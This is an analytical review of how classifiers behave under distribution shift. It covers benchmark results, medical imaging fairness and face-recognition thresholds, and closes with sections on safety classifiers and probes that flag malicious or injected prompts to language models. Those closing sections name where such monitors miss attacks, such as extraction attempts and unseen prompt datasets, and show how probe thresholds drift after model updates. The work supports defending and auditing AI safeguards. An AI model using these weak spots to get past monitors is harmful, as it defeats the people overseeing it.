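The largest comparison on known groups is SubpopBench, by Yang and colleagues. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets: six image, two text, three chest X-ray and one clinical notes. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and reran the best combination with three random seeds.

In the hardest setting, the developer has no labels for the attributes that define the groups, for training or validation. Methods such as group DRO then have to use the classes as groups. Mean worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets was 59.9% for ERM, 64.5% for group DRO, and 66.2% for last-layer retraining, the best method. Just Train Twice did about as well as ERM, at 60.1%, and a method that minimises the loss on the worst fraction of examples did worse, at 57.8%.

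The average gain of 6.3 points from last-layer retraining is very uneven across datasets. Worst-group accuracy rose by 34 points on one set of chest X-rays, 20 on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 11 on another set of X-rays, but fell slightly on average across the other eight datasets. The average gain is therefore usually a poor prediction of the gain on a new dataset.

Yang and colleagues attribute much of this to the type of shift. They trained the features and the last layer separately, using either ordinary training or balanced data for each, and averaged the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

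| Main problem in the training data | Balanced training of the features | Balanced training of the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| A spurious feature | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| A rare class | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| A rare attribute | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| An attribute with no examples | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the last layer can't supply features for kinds of input that were rare or absent in the network's training data, but more varied pretraining may. When Yang and colleagues replaced the usual pretraining images with larger collections, worst-group accuracy consistently rose.

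They also found that stopping training when accuracy on the worst class was highest, which needs no group labels, gave worst-group accuracy on average 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave an average gap of 15.0 points, and a gap of 30.9 on one set of chest X-rays. Worst-class accuracy probably works as a stopping rule because the worst group in these datasets tends to belong to the class on which the model does worst. It would be less useful if the groups were two hospitals with the same mix of classes.

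Whether better average accuracy accompanies better worst-group accuracy depends on how the average weights the groups. In SubpopBench, worst-group accuracy rose with the balanced average, which is accuracy on data that contain every group equally often. Ordinary average accuracy often falls when a method helps the worst group, and Shen and Zhao (2025), in *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, attribute this to a mismatch between the training objective and the test data. In the population with 95% in group A and 5% in group B, the classifier with accuracies of 99% and 60% had an ordinary average of 97.05% and a balanced average of 79.5%. A classifier with accuracies of 95% and 85% would have a lower ordinary average, 94.5%, but a higher balanced average, 90%.

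### Worst-group accuracy against precision

The precision of a prediction such as "ill" is the share of patients with that prediction who really are ill. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is a model's lowest precision across its possible predictions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, the two groups are the ill and the healthy, and a developer lowers the threshold at which a classifier predicts illness.

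| Threshold | Ill, predicted ill | Ill, predicted healthy | Healthy, predicted ill | Healthy, predicted healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 50 | 20 | 880 |
| Low | 85 | 15 | 135 | 765 |

With the high threshold, the classifier is right for 50% of ill patients and 98% of healthy ones, so worst-group accuracy is 50%. With the low threshold, it is right for 85% of both groups, but the precision of its "ill" predictions falls from 71% (50/70) to 39% (85/220). Precision falls because there are nine times as many healthy patients as ill ones, so each point of accuracy lost among the healthy adds nine false alarms, while each point gained among the ill adds only one correct alarm.

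Yang and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental, which seems too strong. A classifier that found 90 of the ill with 20 false alarms would have a worst-group accuracy of 90% and a precision of 82%, better than either row of the table on both measures. One would expect the negative correlation among models that differ mainly in how readily they predict the rare class. But many methods for improving worst-group accuracy change that, so a hospital that looks only at worst-group accuracy could buy a system whose alarms are mostly false.

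### Domains held out of training

Researchers usually simulate an unseen domain by holding one out of training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark built from seven datasets. For each dataset, the developer trains on all domains but one, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this for each domain. The domains may be photographs, sketches and clip art of the same kinds of object. WILDS uses fixed splits instead. It holds out a hospital for tissue slides, camera locations for wildlife photographs, and later years for satellite images, where it reports accuracy in the region where accuracy is lowest.

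Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods under the same conditions and found that carefully tuned ERM matched the best results on DomainBed. Many earlier gains over ERM had come from differences in networks, data and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because a developer with no data from the new domain can't tune the method on it.

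DomainBed scores are averages over held-out domains, so they don't measure worst-case error. Researchers usually choose settings by accuracy on held-back data from the training domains, which discards the kind of model that Teney and colleagues found did best at a new hospital.

### Large pretrained models

ERM no longer matches the best methods on DomainBed when training starts from a large pretrained network. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) compared methods on five DomainBed datasets, starting every method from a version of CLIP. They also split the test images by how well CLIP matched each image to the name of its true class before further training. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

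| Method | All images | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| Aligning features across domains (CORAL) | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| Staying close to CLIP (CLIPood) | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training on the test domain as well | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

ERM made the network worse at new domains than it had been before training. The more successful methods preserve what the network learned in pretraining by limiting how far training moves it from its starting point. CLIPood closed about two thirds of the gap between ERM and training on the test domain for well-matched images, but only about a third for poorly matched ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit the pretraining and learn little new that generalizes. They used the settings recommended by each method's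 inventors instead of DomainBed's search, so better tuning might narrow ERM's deficit.

A held-out domain may also not be new to such a network. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that web image collections cover so many styles that they may include the test domains. Sketches were a new domain for a network trained only on photographs, but CLIP's training data contain many of them.

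The newest large comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), adds sound and other signals to images. It covers 7,402 networks trained on 95 combinations of training and test domains. The table shows mean accuracy (%) for four tasks. The last column gives the accuracy of general-purpose models, versions of CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, used without training on the task.

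| Task | Held-out domain | ERM | Best specialised method | Training on the test domain | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions filmed from the wearer's viewpoint | A kitchen | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 | 39.7 |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon figures | One kind of actor | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| Motor faults | An operating condition | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 | Not tested |
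| Sentiment of speakers | A dataset | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 | Not tested |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ERM as marginal. That is true of two of the tasks, but the gains of eight points on motor faults and five in the kitchens are worth having. It is hard to know which method to use, though, because the best one in the kitchens was the worst on motor faults, where it scored slightly below ERM.

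Average accuracy also doesn't show how well a method does on the hardest domain. The best method for motor faults averaged 78.2% accuracy but reached only 51.1% under one operating condition. On actions performed by different actors, one method beat ERM on average (69.4% against 68.9%) but did worse on cartoon figures, the hardest domain (51.8% against 53.4%). Differences this small may be noise.

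General-purpose models did very well when the domains differed in visual style, which web images cover thoroughly. They were 20 points behind ERM in the kitchens, where they had to tell apart similar actions from an unusual viewpoint. This result suggests that web pretraining covered that kind of task badly. It does not establish a limit on current systems, because the models tested are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

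*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on data with varying shares of examples containing spurious features. As that share rose, both models improved on types of spurious feature that were absent from training but got worse on ordinary examples.

### From a correlation to a guarantee

A line that fits closely can reduce the labelling needed. For the satellite images, R² is 0.984, so a model's typical distance from the line is √(1 − 0.984), or about 13%, of the spread between models. If the models' shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the line predicts a similar new model's shifted accuracy to within a point or two. The prediction may fail for a different kind of model. On the wildlife photographs, for example, pretrained networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch.

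R² does not depend on the height of the fitted line. If every model lost another 20 points of accuracy at the new hospital, R² would stay the same, but the best available model might miss the target. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data would still be sensible, but it would not guarantee meeting the target.

Testing many models doesn't show how they would perform in other domains either. If 3,000 models all meet the target at one new hospital, the developer has still tested only one new hospital. Holding out each of three kitchens in turn gives three test domains. Even if those kitchens were a random sample and a method succeeded in all of them, the result would only show, with 95% confidence, that the method fails in fewer than 63% of kitchens.

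A falling line is equally weak evidence that no classifier can reach a target, because a model outside the collection may do better on both datasets, as happened with the tissue slides. Proving that none can requires knowing something about the distributions, such as the share of patients whom two hospitals label differently.

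## Medical, face-recognition and security classifiers outside their training data

Researchers control much of what changes between a benchmark's training and test data, but a hospital, police force or software company that buys a classifier faces changes in people, equipment, labels and software all at once. Studies of such cases show how large the failures are, but they usually can't separate the causes. Most classifiers output a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which it counts as "ill", "same person" or "malicious". This choice matters more in these studies than in most benchmarks.

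The AUC, a common measure of classifier quality, does not depend on this threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. If every score rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but a fixed threshold produces many more alarms.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays. The networks covered four diagnostic labels, six training methods and four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex combined with race). The researchers measured each network's fairness gap, the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients the network misses.

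On new images from MIMIC-CXR itself, ERM produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. The gap was about 20 points for enlarged hearts, and Group DRO and several other methods could close it while keeping roughly the same AUC.

The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. When Yang and colleagues tested the networks on five outside datasets, a network's overall AUC on its original dataset was a good predictor of its AUC on the outside data, but its original fairness gap was not a good predictor of its gap there. Across 16 combinations of label and grouping, the correlation between the original and outside gaps was negative in five and only weakly positive in three. It ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, to −0.50 for collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race.

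A simple identity explains how this can happen. For women and men, for example,

new gap = old gap + change in women's error − change in men's error.

Training on one hospital's data can shrink the first term, but the other two depend on how the move to new data affects each group. A network trained on another collection, CheXpert, missed illness about equally often in women and men. On MIMIC-CXR, its error rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The identity shows which group's error rose more, but not why. The two collections may differ in their patients, X-ray machines and labeling methods, and any of these could affect women more.

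Yang and colleagues also asked how a developer with data from one source should choose a network for use elsewhere. They compared eight selection rules over 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and patient grouping. Choosing networks whose internal features revealed least about a patient's group led to smaller gaps between groups on outside data, on average, than choosing those with the smallest gap on the original source. The best training method was adversarial training, used here to align features across patient groups instead of domains.

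The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the main comparison between rules. With 42 results on each side, the test they name can't give a p-value much below 10⁻¹⁵, even if every result on one side beats every result on the other. They probably treated 1,000 resamplings of the same results as independent data. The 42 combinations also come from only five outside collections, so they provide little evidence of how often the rule would fail on a sixth. Hiding the group is also a bad idea where it matters medically, as sex does for breast cancer.

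Like the certificates for gaps between groups, a small fairness gap does not limit the error. For the label "no finding", networks with smaller gaps tended to have larger differences between groups in how well predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies (r = −0.85 for age). Yang and colleagues used each dataset's labels to choose a new threshold for it. A hospital without labelled images would have to keep the old threshold, and its errors could be larger.

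### Special training methods against ordinary training

For *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2023) trained over 7,000 models with 11 algorithms on ten medical datasets, including X-rays, brain scans and photographs of skin. No method for reducing group differences was significantly better than ERM, either on data from the training source or on data from another source. It mattered more how they chose among the trained models, for example by picking the one with the best overall performance or the Pareto-optimal one with the best AUC in its worst group.

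The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Suppose a network gives every elderly patient a score that is one unit too low. The order of scores among elderly patients stays the same, so the AUC within that group is unaffected, but a threshold shared by all patients misses too many elderly patients who are ill. A method that corrects these scores would close the gap in missed illness that Yang and colleagues measure, but leave the group AUC, the main measure in MEDFAIR, unchanged.

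The methods may still help, even though the comparison found no significant differences. Five of the ten datasets contain fewer than 600 images or scans, so the comparison could easily have missed a gain of a few points. The tests on new sources used only two pairs of datasets, one of which had 550 brain scans from machines of one magnetic strength and 110 from machines of another. Still, this evidence gives a hospital no good reason to expect any of these methods to beat well-tuned ERM at a new site.

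### One threshold for every face

Face-recognition software compares two photographs and outputs a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system reports that both show the same person. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score at or above the threshold, and a miss occurs when two photographs of one person score below it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial algorithms for both errors. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* fixes one threshold per algorithm so that the overall false-match rate is 3 in 100,000, then measures the rate within each group, comparing people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives these figures for one algorithm at one threshold:

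| Group | False matches |
|---|---|
| Men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland | 1 in 16,000 |
| Women aged 20 or under born in Kenya | 1 in 200 |
| Women over 65 born in Nigeria | 1 in 72 |

The rate in the last group is more than 200 times that in the first. All three are above the overall rate, probably because strangers of the same age, sex and origin look more alike than strangers in general. The images are high-quality portraits, so bad photography is not the explanation. NIST attributes the differences to training data that lack diversity and to training that does not try to equalise false matches. Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (September 2026) that such differences remained in the newest results.

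Rates this low matter because police and border agencies search large databases. In an example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false-match rate is 1 in 100,000 between two women and 1 in 10 million between two men, and the software never matches a woman to a man. If the person in the photograph is not in the database, a search returns a wrong person about 20% of the time for a woman and 0.8% for a man, even though the database holds four times as many men.

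The composition of the database also affects the measured gap between groups. In one of NIST's search tests, East Asian women had about 200 times as many false alarms as East European women. The database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women, so the ratio per comparison was closer to 60. A police force with a different database would get a different ratio from the same software.

### Why a threshold for each group is a different promise

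A face-recognition system could use a separate threshold for each group, chosen to produce the same false-match rate in every group. Suppose scores for two strangers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in group A and 1 in group B. For two photographs of the same person, the mean is 6 in both groups.

| Threshold | False matches, A | False matches, B | Misses, A | Misses, B |
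|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for everyone | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 4 for A, 5 for B | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 5 for everyone | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 32,000 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Separate thresholds equalise the false match rates but make the miss rates unequal. They also amount to a separate classifier for each group, so the guarantee holds only if the system correctly identifies each person's group. If it assigns a member of B to A, that person faces the 1 in 740 rate again. According to NIST, a system usually can't adjust its threshold to the person in the photograph, so it uses the same one for everyone.

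NIST advises setting that threshold for the group with the most false alarms, as in the last row. This gives a worst-group guarantee for false matches but increases misses for everyone. Whether that is a good trade depends on the use. A traveller whom an airport gate fails to recognise can show a passport to an officer, while a false match in a police search can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

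The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that police use to compare photographs of suspects with custody images in the Police National Database. At a low threshold, the false-alarm rates were 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, so an audit by race alone would not have shown that the rate for Black women was nearly twice the rate for Black people overall.

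Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. For investigators, a stricter system has a drawback, since some of the suspects it leaves out may be the right ones.

The Home Office has since bought a replacement, which it says has no statistically significant bias. Such a finding is not a guarantee, and it is easiest to reach when false alarms are rare. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy notes that the National Physical Laboratory, in an earlier test of a live system used by London's police, found no significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.6 or above. Computer Weekly reports that Black people had significantly more false alarms at 0.58 and 0.56. At 0.6, the false-alarm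 rate was 1 in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000 faces. With 6,000 people tested per group, each group would have about one false alarm on average. Even if one group had five and another had one, the difference would not be significant (p = 0.22).

How police handle a match also matters. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, describes an official inspection published in November 2026. The inspectors found that the search algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, that some investigators did not know a match is only a lead, and that some users uploaded blurred images. A laboratory test with good photographs does not measure any of these problems.

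### Learning which dataset a prompt came from

Companies that run language models use classifiers to flag malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content or instructions hidden in a document. Developers usually train these classifiers on a mix of many public datasets and test them on held-back examples from the same datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, instead held out one whole dataset at a time, as DomainBed does with domains. The benchmark had 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The main classifier was a probe, a linear rule applied to a language model's internal activations.

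The AUC was 0.996 on the ordinary test and 0.912 on held-out datasets. It also fell with three other language models, by 8.0 to 16.5 points on a 100-point scale. The table shows the main classifier's accuracy on the six datasets with official test sets.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset held out | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
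| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies in each table row come from different samples of the same dataset. This matters most for deepset, whose test set has only 116 prompts, so its 2.5-point gap is within sampling noise.

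A classifier can do well in the ordinary test by learning which dataset a prompt comes from. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. The enron dataset, for example, consists of harmless business emails. A classifier that treats anything formatted like an email as harmless gets all of these right, both in training and in the ordinary test, but fails on a new dataset of emails that contain malicious instructions. Even in a mixed dataset, a phrase may correlate with one label only because of how the dataset's makers collected the examples.

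Fomin trained a second classifier to identify each prompt's dataset from the activations, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Always naming the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. Fomin also retrained the main classifier without each dataset in turn. Among the 50 features with the most weight, 14 had weights that fell by at least half or changed sign in at least one of these runs.

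It is less clear whether these shortcuts cause the whole gap. Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features took their place, and Fomin does not claim that the 14 features are the cause. When Fomin deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset, accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, but it rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. These directions apparently also carry information about whether a prompt is malicious. Seven standard remedies, including adversarial training, reweighting and class balancing, changed the overall result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

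Two other factors could explain part of the gap. The makers of the datasets may disagree about what counts as malicious, and no classifier can remove errors caused by conflicting labels. The held-out AUC also pools scores from a different classifier for each dataset, and those scores may not be on the same scale. This pooling does not affect the drops in accuracy within single datasets.

The pooled score is a poor guide to the worst dataset. On HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, the held-out classifier caught 42.8%. On InjecAgent, a probe of one language model caught 98.9% of the malicious prompts and a probe of a smaller model caught none, although both had an AUC above 0.99 in the ordinary test. Products already in use also do badly on some kinds of prompt. LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 15.2% of attempts to extract hidden information, while PromptGuard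 2 caught 36.7% of the harmful requests and all of the extraction attempts. All of these figures come from fixed prompts, so they do not measure how well the classifiers work against people who adapt to them.

### Deepfake detectors on unseen generators

Delibaşoğlu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Limits of Vision Foundation Models in Facial Deepfake Detection*, trained eight detectors on about 41,000 real and manipulated faces, then tested them on images from programs whose output was not in the training data. MidJourney generates whole images, while CollabDiff and StyleCLIP edit faces. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

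| Detector | Familiar data | MidJourney | CollabDiff | StyleCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised vision transformer | 90.9 | 99.1 | 50.8 | 43.6 |
| DINOv3 | 99.2 | 88.8 | 53.2 | 31.9 |
| C-RADIOv4 | 83.8 | 93.5 | 57.7 | 64.0 |
| InceptionResNet | 98.4 | 99.1 | 25.5 | 13.5 |
| FreqNet | 98.8 | 87.5 | 86.5 | 26.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 98.6 | 88.5 | 50.0 | 26.1 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 96.5 | 95.4 | 44.4 | 23.2 |
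| Binary neural network | 96.2 | 91.9 | 50.3 | 32.1 |

Accuracy on familiar data did not predict worst-case accuracy. C-RADIOv4 was the worst detector on familiar faces but the best on StyleCLIP. FreqNet, which looks for traces in an image's frequencies, was far ahead of the other detectors on CollabDiff but near the bottom on StyleCLIP.

On CollabDiff, five of the eight detectors caught close to or above 99% of the fakes, but four of those five also called nearly every real photograph fake. The accuracy of a detector that always answers "fake" equals the share of fakes in the test, which is 50% when half of the images are fake and about 26% in the StyleCLIP test. EfficientNet-B0's lower accuracy on StyleCLIP therefore reflects the smaller share of fakes, not a worse detector.

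The real photographs in these two tests were only about 90 by 120 pixels, and enlarging them blurs the fine detail that detectors rely on. Delibaşoğlu names this as a main cause of the failures. Because the tests introduced a new generator and low-resolution photographs together, the results don't show how much each contributed. Testing the detectors on the same fakes mixed with high-resolution real photographs would help separate the two effects. The failures matter to users who receive blurred photographs whatever the cause, though a better camera may solve the problem.

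Accuracy also depends on the threshold. A new threshold might have improved some detectors' accuracy if they still scored the fakes higher than the real photographs. The AUC would show whether they did.

### When the model under a probe changes

A fixed threshold can fail even if the people and prompts stay the same. Updating a language model, for example, changes the activations that a probe takes as input. Shire and Kim (November 2026) measured the effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. For each of 16 public model updates, they trained a probe on the old model, set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied both unchanged to the new model. They tested two of the updates again with a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 tests.

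In ten of the 18, the share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. In another test, the probe became too lenient. It caught 73.8% of harmful prompts before the update and 36.5% afterwards, and the AUC again barely changed.

If benign scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean score. If an update raises all scores by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and 15% of benign prompts exceed it. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same. In the later set of nine updates, changes in the mean and spread of the benign scores accounted for the change in the flagging rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of measurements.

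Shire and Kim found failures in eight of the first nine tests, where every update started from a raw model, and in three of the later nine, where all but one started from a model that already followed instructions. The two sets of tests also differed in prompt format and data, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

The developer can repair the threshold without new labels by running a stored set of benign prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim tried this, the flagging rate returned to within about 2% of its target. A check based on the AUC would rarely have prompted the repair, since it detected only 1.9% of the damaging changes across the layers they examined. A check that estimated the flagging rate from the stored prompts detected 91.8%.

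The new threshold controls false alarms on prompts like the stored ones, but it doesn't restore detection, which was 35.1% in the worst case above, down from 39.6% before the update. It also controls only the average false-alarm rate over benign prompts. Shire and Kim separately tested 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a set designed to catch excessive caution. In the largest rise, a probe at one layer of the model flagged 48.0% of them after an update, up from 5.3%. A developer who wants to limit false alarms on such prompts has to treat them as a group and set the threshold by that group's false-alarm rate, as NIST advises for faces, and will then miss more harmful prompts.
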